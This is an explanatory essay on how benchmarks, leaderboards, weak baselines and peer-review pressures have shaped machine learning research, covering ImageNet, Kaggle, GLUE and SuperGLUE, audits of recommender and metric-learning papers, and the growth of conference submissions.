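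Nobody is sure why researchers overfitted so little. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that competing programs are too alike for luck to separate them much. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points to the 1,000 categories, since a wrong answer reveals less about the right one than it does on a yes-or-no test. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers already behave somewhat like the Ladder, building on results that beat the record and ignoring the rest. If so, the fixation on records that critics complain about has helped to protect the test set.

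### Kaggle

ImageNet is only one benchmark, so Roelofs and some of the same colleagues looked for overfitting on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had cited Kaggle as a place where overfitting was obvious. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winner.

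In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little overfitting. The gaps among the best submissions were larger than chance would produce, but typically under one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had odd or tiny test sets, such as one with 90 public examples.

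Kaggle contestants often compete for cash; Orr and Kang describe a competition that offered over $110,000. So a money prize does not by itself lead to inflated scores. But these contestants have a good reason to avoid overfitting, because the private test will reveal it before anyone wins. Researchers publishing a paper face no such test unless somebody builds one, as Recht and colleagues did. The Kaggle results are therefore better evidence about the method than about academic incentives.

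### Whether a productive race does harm

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder and worked on the Kaggle study, is a prominent defender of benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the criticism, including the charge that benchmarks favor large technology companies. He argues that they worked anyway, because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another even though their scores do not. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a deliberately messy collection of web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. They retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it and got the same ranking.

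Hardt admits that the field got away with its methods largely by luck, and he does not expect the luck to last. Companies now train language models on much of the internet, so the training data may include the test questions, and a model may rank higher because its data included more of them. Companies can also try out many versions privately before publishing one. His defense is strongest for the years when everyone trained on the same photographs.

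The race in those years is hard to call a trap in Alexander's sense, where everyone ends up worse off. Error rates fell from 28 percent to about 2 percent, and most of that improvement was real. The competition probably helped, since a public win persuaded nearly everyone to switch methods within a year, but it is uncertain how much. Russakovsky and colleagues also credit the size of the dataset and faster computer chips, both of which researchers could have used without a contest.

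Recht and colleagues' new test sets can rule out overfitting to the original one, but not unfair comparisons between methods. If an author tunes a new method for months and an old one for an afternoon, the old one will do badly on both the original and the new photographs, and the ranking will stay the same.

Another objection is to the progress itself. If, as Yudkowsky thinks, researchers are using up the time left to make AI safe, a race that produces real advances does more damage than one that produces empty records. But that is an objection to fast progress in general, and would apply just as much if the researchers had cooperated.

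## GLUE and SuperGLUE: how language leaderboards shaped what was published

In April 2018, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gave language researchers a counterpart to the ImageNet challenge. It combined nine existing datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, with a website that scored and ranked programs. Most language programs could then do only one task, and the designers, nearly all at universities, wanted to encourage a more general command of English. They released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019. Researchers have since moved on from both, but at the time GLUE was the field's "general marker of progress", according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

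The GLUE tasks are short exercises. In one, the program decides whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a movie review is favorable, and in a third whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In four others, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, which is called entailment.

A program's rank depended on a single number, the average of its scores on all the tasks. Each task counted equally, and if a task had two measures, the organizers averaged those first. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept this method and said they knew of no fair way to weight the tasks. With equal weights, one question in SuperGLUE's smallest test, which has 146 questions, counts as much as nearly 70 in its largest, which has 10,000.

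### How quickly programs passed the human score

In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* measured how well people do on GLUE. They hired online workers, gave them 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers on each of up to 500 test questions. The workers scored 87.1 and the best program at the time scored 83.9. About six weeks later, a new program scored 88.4.

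SuperGLUE's designers chose eight tasks from about 30 proposals, dropping those that were too easy for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They expected the remaining gap between programs and people to be hard to close, but Microsoft's DeBERTa closed it in 19 months.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Best program at release | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human score | 87.1 | 89.8 |
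| First known score above it | 88.4 (by July 2019) | 89.9 (December 2020) |

DeBERTa won by about 0.1, roughly what a program gains by correctly answering one more of the 146 questions in the smallest test. By early January 2021 a combination of several DeBERTa models had raised the score to 90.3. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, pointed out that this did not mean programs had overtaken people on every task. The table below uses the results in *DeBERTa* (2020), averaged for tasks that have two measures.

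| SuperGLUE task | Humans | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Filling in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.5 |
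| What a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 |

DeBERTa had a higher average score than people on SuperGLUE, but people still scored higher on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead came from its nine-point advantage on MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences. Without that task, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

The human scores were also unreliable. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, could not find out how much the people who answered the several-sentence questions had earned, and suspect that poor pay explains their many mistakes. Workers on the news task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On the yes-or-no task, people answered only 100 of more than 3,200 questions. With a sample that small, chance typically moves the score by about three points, twice DeBERTa's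 lead. Some of the official answers were wrong too. One passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, but the official answer says it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel.

People also saw far fewer examples than the programs did. On GLUE's Quora task, people saw 20, while BERT trained on 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 examples per task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

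Critics can exaggerate too. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) put humans back in first place on SuperGLUE using averages that penalize low scores more heavily, but it also added two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out and that people do well on. On the eight official tasks alone, the geometric mean still puts DeBERTa ahead of humans, by 89.9 to 89.1.

### Shortcuts

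A more serious problem was that programs could find the right answers without understanding the sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied this on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's entailment tasks. From "The judge was paid by the actor" it follows that the actor paid the judge. A program could get this right by noticing that the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But the same shortcut would also lead it to conclude, wrongly, that the actor paid the judge from "The actor was paid by the judge".

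MNLI's training data contains 2,158 pairs of sentences where this shortcut works and 261 where it fails, so it is right 89 percent of the time. Training on these examples therefore does little to push a program toward a better method. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 new pairs covering this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them.

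BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test. On the new pairs it scored 95 to 99 percent where the shortcuts worked, but only 4 to 16 percent where they failed, though guessing would have given 50. Overall it got about 55 percent right. Three linguists got 97 percent. Online workers found the pairs hard and got 76 percent, but did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

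McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8 percent. BERT answered nearly all the new pairs correctly, though it sometimes failed on types of sentence they had left out of the added data. Its score on MNLI's test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4, so anyone following the leaderboard would hardly have noticed that BERT had stopped making a basic mistake.

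This weakness differs from the overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for on ImageNet by collecting new photographs in the same way as the old ones. New sentences collected in the same way as the original sentences would probably have contained the same shortcuts, so the programs would have kept their high scores.

BERT did something similar on a task outside GLUE, in which a program must choose the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that BERT's best score was 77 percent, three points below untrained people. But it got 71 percent when it saw only the two candidate assumptions, without the argument. The wording gave it clues. When only one assumption contained the word "not", picking that one was right 61 percent of the time. Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of every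 question so that the clues canceled out, and BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance. The original 77 percent also overstated BERT's usual performance, since it was the best of 20 runs and the median was 71.

None of this was cheating, and the teams at the top of the leaderboards may not have known about the shortcuts. Declerck and colleagues argue that competing teams tend to concentrate on scores and neglect studying their programs' mistakes, but do not measure how often this happened. GLUE's designers had provided a separate test to help researchers find such mistakes. The best programs in mid-2019 scored 0.42 on it and people 0.80, but it did not count towards the ranking.

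### "Reject if not SOTA"

Researchers could not easily ignore the leaderboards because high scores helped them publish. Some reviewers follow a rule of thumb, "reject if not SOTA", by which a paper makes no contribution unless it beats the best published score. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, criticized this rule in a 2020 blog post and blamed it on poor reviewing, too many papers and an excessive regard for benchmarks.

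Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, add that reviewers have a poorly defined task because they must compare very different kinds of papers, such as one that presents a new dataset and one that presents a faster program. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* says that an overworked reviewer looks for one reason to give a low score, such as the lack of a record score, an unfashionable topic or non-native English, and then moves on.

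The rule is sensible in requiring authors to compare a new method with the best existing one, since readers otherwise cannot tell whether it is any good. It goes wrong when reviewers also insist that the new method do better. A program that is almost as accurate but needs much less computing power then counts as a failure, and so does a careful study of why a method works. Authors also have a strong reason not to check whether their method's lead would survive a fair comparison.

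ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), eventually gave reviewers a list of common problems in reviews, which includes rejecting a paper for not beating the state of the art. The list is good evidence that reviewers did this, but not of how often. Rogers became a program chair of the association's 2023 conference. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organizers also worked on finding suitable reviewers for unusual kinds of paper.

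### Church and Kordoni on the causes

Church and Kordoni think state-of-the-art chasing begins with assigning papers to the wrong reviewers, so they would approve of better matching. ACL Rolling Review had abolished the subject areas whose organizers used to know the experts, and it required all authors to review, including students. Church and Kordoni argue that reviewers who don't understand a paper tend to give it a middling or low score, in effect abstaining, and that this is usually enough to get it rejected. A record benchmark score is therefore appealing to authors.

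They reject the excuse that there are too many papers. Church himself assigned the papers for a 1999 conference to subcommittees, spending about two minutes on each paper. At that rate, ten people would need at most two days to sort the 3,000 papers that ACL received in November 2021. They would also recruit reviewers from the authors a paper cites, who are more likely to know the subject than authors who have submitted papers.

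Church and Kordoni also blame a lack of leadership. Senior people in universities, companies and government agencies used to set the field's long-term goals, and their benchmarks served those goals. Now, they argue, researchers pick topics from websites that list leaderboards and popular datasets. Because there are so many students, they have a lot of influence on these sites, and their main worry is the next conference. Without better advice, they will choose projects that reviewers are likely to accept.

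The new reviewing system may have made the problem worse, but it cannot have started it, because ACL's main conference first used the system in 2022 and the reviewer Rogers complained about was judging papers for a 2019 conference. Unqualified reviewers could still be part of the cause, since submissions were growing long before 2022. If they are, better reviewers who can judge quality would reduce the race even if authors wanted prestige as much as ever.

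### What a ranking by score leaves out

Even a perfectly fair ranking by score would be a poor guide for many users. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) explains why, using the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, and also from a model that is smaller, faster or fairer. On a leaderboard, a gain in accuracy counts only if it changes the model's rank, and the other qualities don't count.

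One example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that is 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and keeps 97 percent of BERT's performance. In the table's hypothetical figures, BERT gets 90 percent of the questions right on some task and takes 16 seconds to answer a batch.

| Illustration | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 87% |
| Size (BERT = 100) | 100 | 60 |
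| Time per batch | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |

A company that sorts its mail overnight would probably choose BERT, but the maker of a phone app might well choose DistilBERT, even though BERT ranks higher on the leaderboard. A model can even hold the record and be of no use to most researchers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention OpenAI's GPT-3, which set several records in 2020 but was too large for other researchers to reproduce, and OpenAI let only some people use it.

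DistilBERT also counts against their argument, since its developers built it without any leaderboard to win. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that people make efficient models because users want them, but reply that there would be more of these models if leaderboards took efficiency into account. They would require submitters to report each model's size, speed and energy use, so that users could rank models by whatever they care about. Leaderboard users were still asking for something like this in 2026, when seven of the eight computer scientists Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said leaderboards should show costs.

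### Why some computer scientists feel no pressure

In the same interviews, only the three language researchers felt pressure to compare with the best system. The two researchers in human-computer interaction said that their reviewers accept older models because publishing takes time. The two in systems and privacy said that their field judges papers by theoretical guarantees, such as a proof of how much personal information a program can leak.

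People in every field need publications, so the contrast probably comes more from how each field judges its papers than from differences in ambition. Reviewers of language papers can look at a single score on a common test, while reviewers of privacy papers can check proofs.

Chance is not a good explanation for the pattern. If field made no difference and three of the eight people felt the pressure, the chance that they would be exactly the three language researchers is 1 in 56. This figure overstates the evidence, however, because Sadeghi and colleagues looked for many patterns, and some would turn up by luck. They also recruited through a single university department and personal contacts, so the pattern may reflect local habits. They asked only about leaderboards, but privacy researchers may compete just as hard to publish the strongest proof.

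Commercial interest is another possible explanation. By 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, and the five best systems all came from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Baidu. A university researcher trying to beat the record therefore often has to beat a company. One interviewee thought this unfair, because reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model that no university could afford to run. Language processing has a popular leaderboard and rich companies competing on it, and the interviews cannot separate their effects. A field with a popular leaderboard and no commercial interest would allow a better comparison, but the study did not include one.

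## Recommender systems and metric learning: audits of claimed progress

The organizers of ImageNet and GLUE scored every entry on their own servers, but in most machine learning papers the authors test both the new method and the baselines, the older or simpler methods it has to beat. They usually pick the datasets too. Because authors want their own method to win, several groups of researchers have repeated published experiments, taking equal care over the new methods and the baselines.

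### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products someone will like, mostly from the past choices of many people. In the late 2010s neural networks took over this research, and many papers announced improvements. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 such papers published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven, because the other papers' authors had not provided working code or usable data. They then compared the seven with a handful of simple methods that they had first tuned. Tuning means searching for good values of the settings that a program does not learn from data, such as how many similar customers to consult when making a suggestion.

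Six of the seven neural networks often lost to simple methods. In one test, each program tried to guess an item that a user of the review site Epinions had chosen, and succeeded if the item was among its top five suggestions. A neural network succeeded 42 percent of the time, while suggesting the most popular items to everyone succeeded 54 percent of the time. The network's inventors had not made this comparison. The seventh network clearly beat the simple methods but did not always beat a linear model from 2011.

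*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) was a larger follow-up covering 26 papers. The team could rerun 12 of them and found that simpler methods could beat 11. The twelfth clearly beat them on only one dataset. The audit took 253 days of computing time and involved training about 41,000 models. The team could not reproduce the other 14 papers. It wrote to their authors and got no reply about ten.

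The audit's comparison was slightly unfair to the networks, because each faced several baselines and the best of several benefits from chance. One baseline was published only in 2019, so the researchers who proposed the networks could not have known about it. But in eight of the 12 cases, long-known methods, such as recommending what similar users chose, outperformed the network.

### Metric learning

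Metric learning trains a program to judge how similar two items are, for instance whether two photographs show the same species of bird. Most papers in the field propose a new loss function, the formula that measures the program's error during training. The classic contrastive loss of 2006 pulls pairs of the same kind together and pushes other pairs apart. Many later papers reported results more than twice as good as those from the contrastive loss.

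In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested 14 methods with the same network and training procedure. They tuned each method over 50 rounds without looking at the test set, then trained it ten times and averaged the scores. The table gives the share of test photographs whose closest match belongs to the same class.

| Photographs | Network before this training | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016–2019 |
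|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

More than a decade of work had added three or four points on two of the datasets and nothing on the third. Even these figures favor the newer methods, because the last column shows whichever of 12 methods did best on each dataset. Testing every method under the same conditions can also be unfair to some. One newer method did poorly when it trained on 32 photographs at a time, as in the main experiment, but caught up with the rest when it trained on 256.

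### How a false gain arises

The simplest cause is an under-tuned baseline. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss to a single 2016 paper. Its program compared only half as many pairs as there were photographs in each batch, which for a batch of 32 means 16 of a possible 496 pairs. Later authors copied the poor scores instead of running the old method themselves, so each new method seemed to be a huge advance. Some authors also gave their own method a better network. A widely cited 2017 paper used one that was already about eight points ahead on bird photographs before any metric learning.

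Weak baselines can also spread through a field. Neural Collaborative Filtering, a recommender from 2017, became the standard baseline for later neural networks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and that linear models beat it on the other. A later network could therefore beat Neural Collaborative Filtering, the supposed state of the art, and still perform worse than a method from the 1990s.

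Choosing settings on the test set can also inflate a paper's results. Researchers are supposed to make such choices on a separate part of the data, the validation set. A network's score goes up and down during training, so the author has to decide when to stop. If the author checks the test score after every pass through the training data and reports the highest, that score partly reflects luck with those test examples, and the baselines may not have had the same help. In the larger recommender audit, at least seven of the 12 papers had done this or something like it. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers did it too. This differs from the slow, field-wide overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for on ImageNet and hardly found, because a single author can gain this advantage quickly.

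Data leakage is a more basic error, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small images. About a tenth of its test images had near-copies in the training set, so a program could do well on those images by remembering them. Scores fell by as much as 14 percent once researchers removed the duplicates.

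A faulty data split can distort scores even without leakage. The recommender SpectralCF was about 50 percent better than the best simple method on the test set that its authors had published. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that this test set contained many more popular films than a random split would produce. When they split the same data at random, as the paper had described, SpectralCF scored slightly lower than a method that recommends the most popular films to everyone. They asked the authors about this and received no explanation.

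The last route is reporting the best random run. Training a neural network involves chance, for example in its starting values, so the same program gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of ten runs will then lie, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46 points.

An author whose program really scores 70.0 can typically report about 70.46 without improving it. More runs give a larger false gain, though each extra run adds less.

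| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

If an author compares the best of ten runs with a single run of an equally good rival, the author's method will win ten times out of 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the highest. The margins of error that Musgrave and colleagues published for bird images imply standard deviations of roughly 0.25 to 0.8 points, so the best of ten runs would typically beat the average by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Many papers in the field claimed gains of only a few points and gave no margin of error.

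### How widespread the problem is

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticized testing practices across machine learning, from computer vision to robot control, and found much the same faults across these fields. In document search, a method from 2004 still outperformed every neural network developed through 2019. In machine translation, small differences in how researchers compute the usual score could change it by 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one dataset were only 0.14 points apart. Liao and colleagues also sampled 103 papers at random from major conferences and found that about two-thirds used three datasets or fewer.

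*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a more recent review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them published since 2023. Both reviews set out to collect criticism, so they are good evidence of how many kinds of research have these problems, but not of what share of papers have them.

Oh accepted the published scores as correct and examined only the basis for claiming the state of the art. More than half of the leaderboard comparisons failed at least one of his three tests. A lead is too small if it is at most a fifth of the typical variation in the gap from task to task. It is inconsistent if the leader wins 60 percent of the tasks or fewer, and unstable if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse it.

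The stability test is harsh because it removes the tasks that help the leader most, and leaders failed it more often than any other test on eight of the ten leaderboards. Adding more tasks does not solve the problem. On the benchmark of school and professional exams, the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. The failure rate also depends on the measure of error. With the same forecasting models and data, 62 percent of comparisons failed under one common measure and 75 percent under another.

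Newer audits show that the old faults persist. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which covers programs that learn from networks such as links between web pages, found that 67 percent of papers gave at least one result significantly worse than one already on record for the same method. A paper with many baselines counted if even one fell short, and the share of individual results that did so was lower, reaching 30 percent on the worst dataset. In physics simulation, *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) warns against treating a benchmark's own baseline scores as targets, because its creators had done little tuning for each model.

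Sometimes the methods being compared do not have the same information. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark for making predictions from databases, where some methods were given years of records that others were not. Without those records, one model's scores dropped by more than ten points on two tasks.

Fields that have been audited have improved in some ways. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) credits such work with making research more transparent, but finds that the same datasets and evaluation habits still dominate. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined a newer family of recommenders and found that none of the papers had shared code for their baselines. In metric learning, *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) followed Musgrave and colleagues' procedure,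 with ten runs and margins of error, to compare its new method with a few strong rivals. This comparison appears in an appendix, and the paper leaves a full recheck of recent methods to others.

### Racing or carelessness

These errors could come from a race for prestige or from ordinary carelessness. A race should produce more errors where competition is stronger, while carelessness should produce them at about the same rate everywhere.

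Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why the errors nearly always help the author, because random mistakes would sometimes hurt the new method instead of the old one. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on adding artificial examples of rare categories to training data, found that 68 of 69 studies proposing a method reported it as the best. A method that won in one study then ranked below the new proposal in every later study that included it. The only study to report no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a plan registered in advance.

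Random mistakes could still produce this pattern if authors and reviewers discard papers whose new method loses. As in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, nobody would have to cheat or even hurry. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may play a role, since researchers work hard on their own method and look less hard for settings that would make a rival win. They also suspect neural networks are easier to publish than simple methods, because reviewers might criticize a paper for not using the latest technology.

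Lack of time cannot fully explain why many authors compared their neural network mainly with other networks. On a standard set of a million film ratings, Neural Collaborative Filtering took four hours to train, so trying 50 settings would take more than eight days, and a researcher in a race might well skip that. A good linear model took four minutes, so trying 50 settings would take just over three hours. Authors in a hurry should therefore have kept the quick baselines and skipped the slow ones. Fashion or ignorance of older work fits this part of the evidence better.

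*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many papers written by AI agents also compared their methods mainly with older or easier baselines. AI agents have no careers to advance, but they may have learned this practice from papers by people who do, so the finding is only weak evidence against the importance of careers.

There is also good evidence that these faults can arise without a leaderboard. Feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a dataset a program should use, has neither a leaderboard nor standard baselines. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), new feature selection methods beat almost all their rivals in the papers that introduce them, but do less well when independent researchers test them. A new method's win rate also falls as authors add datasets and baselines.

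The same thing happens outside mainstream machine learning. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) audited work on designing the shapes of mechanical parts and found that eight of 28 claims of greater speed did not compare solutions of equal quality. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), researchers had language models write simple programs for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals. On 12 tasks, these programs did at least as well as the published neural network. Researchers who publish in such journals also compete to advance their careers, even without a leaderboard.

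The share of bad comparisons cannot be used to rank fields by how hard people compete. The figures for recommenders (eleven of 12), papers on graphs (67 percent) and speed claims (eight of 28) measure different things. Oh's figures can be compared on a single scale, and they don't suggest that competition leads to more failures. The failure rate he found was lowest on a language model benchmark, where competition is surely intense, and highest in time series forecasting. He does not claim to explain the differences, which may arise because forecasting tasks vary more. Across the six major conferences whose abstracts he searched, the number of accepted papers grew from about 8,600 in 2021 to 20,600 in 2025, but the share mentioning the state of the art fell slightly, from 33 to 29 percent. That share measures boasting, though, and is weak evidence about errors.

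Competition may do more to keep mistakes from being corrected than to cause them. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers rarely reimplement old methods and publish the results, because a paper with a new method is much more likely to be accepted. They cite an economic model in which competing researchers prefer to publish their failures, as long as the race is not winner-takes-all. If that is right, fiercer competition would leave more bad baselines uncorrected, even if it did not create any.

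The audits show that errors are widespread, but they cannot test whether rivalry makes them worse. That would require measures of both rivalry and quality, which Hill and Stein had for proteins. Graph learning might come closest to allowing such a test. With a record of every published score for each method, researchers could check whether baselines fall further short on datasets where many teams publish at once, and whether the same team takes less care on those datasets than on ones where fewer teams publish.

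## NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and ACL: the growth in papers submitted

Competition in machine learning is easiest to measure at its conferences, because organizers publish how many papers they receive. The three largest general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers in natural language processing mostly submit through ACL Rolling Review.

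The table draws on NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the ICLR 2024 count in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a retrospective by ICLR (2026), and ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

| | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |
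| ICLR | 7,262 (2024) | 19,525 (2026) | 169% |
| ACL Rolling Review | 10,518 (January 2026) | 17,087 (May 2026) | 62% |

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The jump in submissions to ACL Rolling Review doesn't measure yearly growth, because some review rounds are always busier than others.

Submission IDs for ICLR 2027 passed 60,000 at the abstract deadline in September 2026, but many abstracts never become papers. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) counted 36,989 papers, excluding the 9 percent that authors had withdrawn or the organizers had thrown out by then. That implies about 40,600 reviewed papers, roughly twice as many as the year before.

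All three general conferences accept about a quarter of what they receive. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4 percent of submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 submissions, many after review, and the acceptance rate among papers that stayed until the end was 39 percent. The NeurIPS chairs report that their 2025 rate was in line with earlier years and that they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, is less sure, citing senior NeurIPS organizers who publicly complained about having to reject papers for lack of room.

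### Why people want more papers

Hiring committees count papers, and university departments have a reason to count them too. CSRankings, a website run by the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences, including these. A paper with n authors gives each author 1/n of a credit. If c₁ to c_N are a department's credits in N research areas, its overall score is

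((c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_N + 1))^(1/N).

A department with 8 credits in one area and 3 in another scores √(9 × 4) = 6. If two of its professors then publish a paper with two students, the department gains half a credit, which raises its score to 6.36 if the paper is in the weaker area and to 6.16 if it is in the stronger one. Splitting credit among coauthors limits what a department can gain by adding names to a paper. Berger defends counting conference papers on the grounds that these conferences are hard to get into, which makes the ranking difficult to game. That defense depends on how well the conferences select papers. The ranking probably matters more to heads of department than to doctoral students, who worry about their own next job.

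In China, paper counts now matter to undergraduates too. Hou (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, describes students who plan their degrees around getting into a good graduate school. One stopped competing on grades in his second year, because good grades from his university would not be enough, and joined a laboratory with the stated aim of publishing a first-author paper. By the time he applied, he had one paper accepted at a top conference and two more under review, and had written to more than 300 possible supervisors.

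Han Xiaoguang, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, interviewed a student who had just begun his third year and had already submitted a paper to ICLR. The student could not clearly explain what problem it addressed or what was new in it. He had gotten the idea from a doctoral student, and the experiments had taken two months. He had hurried because his classmates had submitted papers and because he had heard that doctoral programs in Hong Kong required three top publications.

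In October 2026 Han and more than 100 colleagues published an appeal for "slow research", asking professors not to judge applicants by the number of their papers. Many students were angry because some of the signatories had turned them down, and some had long publication lists themselves. One student told Hou that slowing down was impossible when places were so hard to get.

Places in a research group are scarce, and one group that Hou describes shortlisted more than 200 students. But rumor may also add to the pressure to publish. Xue Tianfan, who signed the appeal, once set himself the same target of three papers, and later learned that his supervisor had no such requirement. Structural biologists similarly expected a much larger penalty for being scooped than they faced.

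### Luck and the value of another try

Reviewers disagree a great deal about which papers are good. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, measured this by sending about a tenth of that year's submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, so about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Reviewing was still much better than chance, since choosing papers at random at the same acceptance rate would have produced about 64 disagreements.

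By these counts, a paper that one committee rejected had about an 18 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 26 percent for a paper picked at random. An author who sends a rejected paper elsewhere unchanged therefore has about two-thirds of the usual chance of acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations to the 2014 NeurIPS submissions. Higher reviewer scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the review process was good at finding weak papers but poor at finding strong ones.

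In 2021, the chairs Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan repeated the experiment, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers as it had the first time. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of papers, and a second run would again have changed about half of the accepted list. Growth had not made selection noticeably more arbitrary by then. The chairs of the 2025 conference offer no new measurement, but they think growth does add noise because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers.

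Noisy reviewing favors people who submit more. Suppose that a team can spend a year on one careful paper with a 40 percent chance of acceptance or on three quick ones with a 20 percent chance each. On average, the careful team gets 0.4 papers accepted and the quick team 0.6. The quick team also has a 49 percent chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 40 percent for the careful team. If reviewers were better at spotting hasty work, and a quick paper had only a 10 percent chance, the quick team would average 0.3 papers, fewer than the careful team. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much extra care improves a real paper's chances. The 2014 citation data suggest that it makes the least difference among the better papers.

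### Who pays for an extra paper

At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 per submission. An author who submits one more paper has roughly a one-in-four chance of adding a publication to their CV, and reviewers have to write about four more reviews. If a review takes five hours, which is only a guess, that is about 20 hours of reviewers' time.

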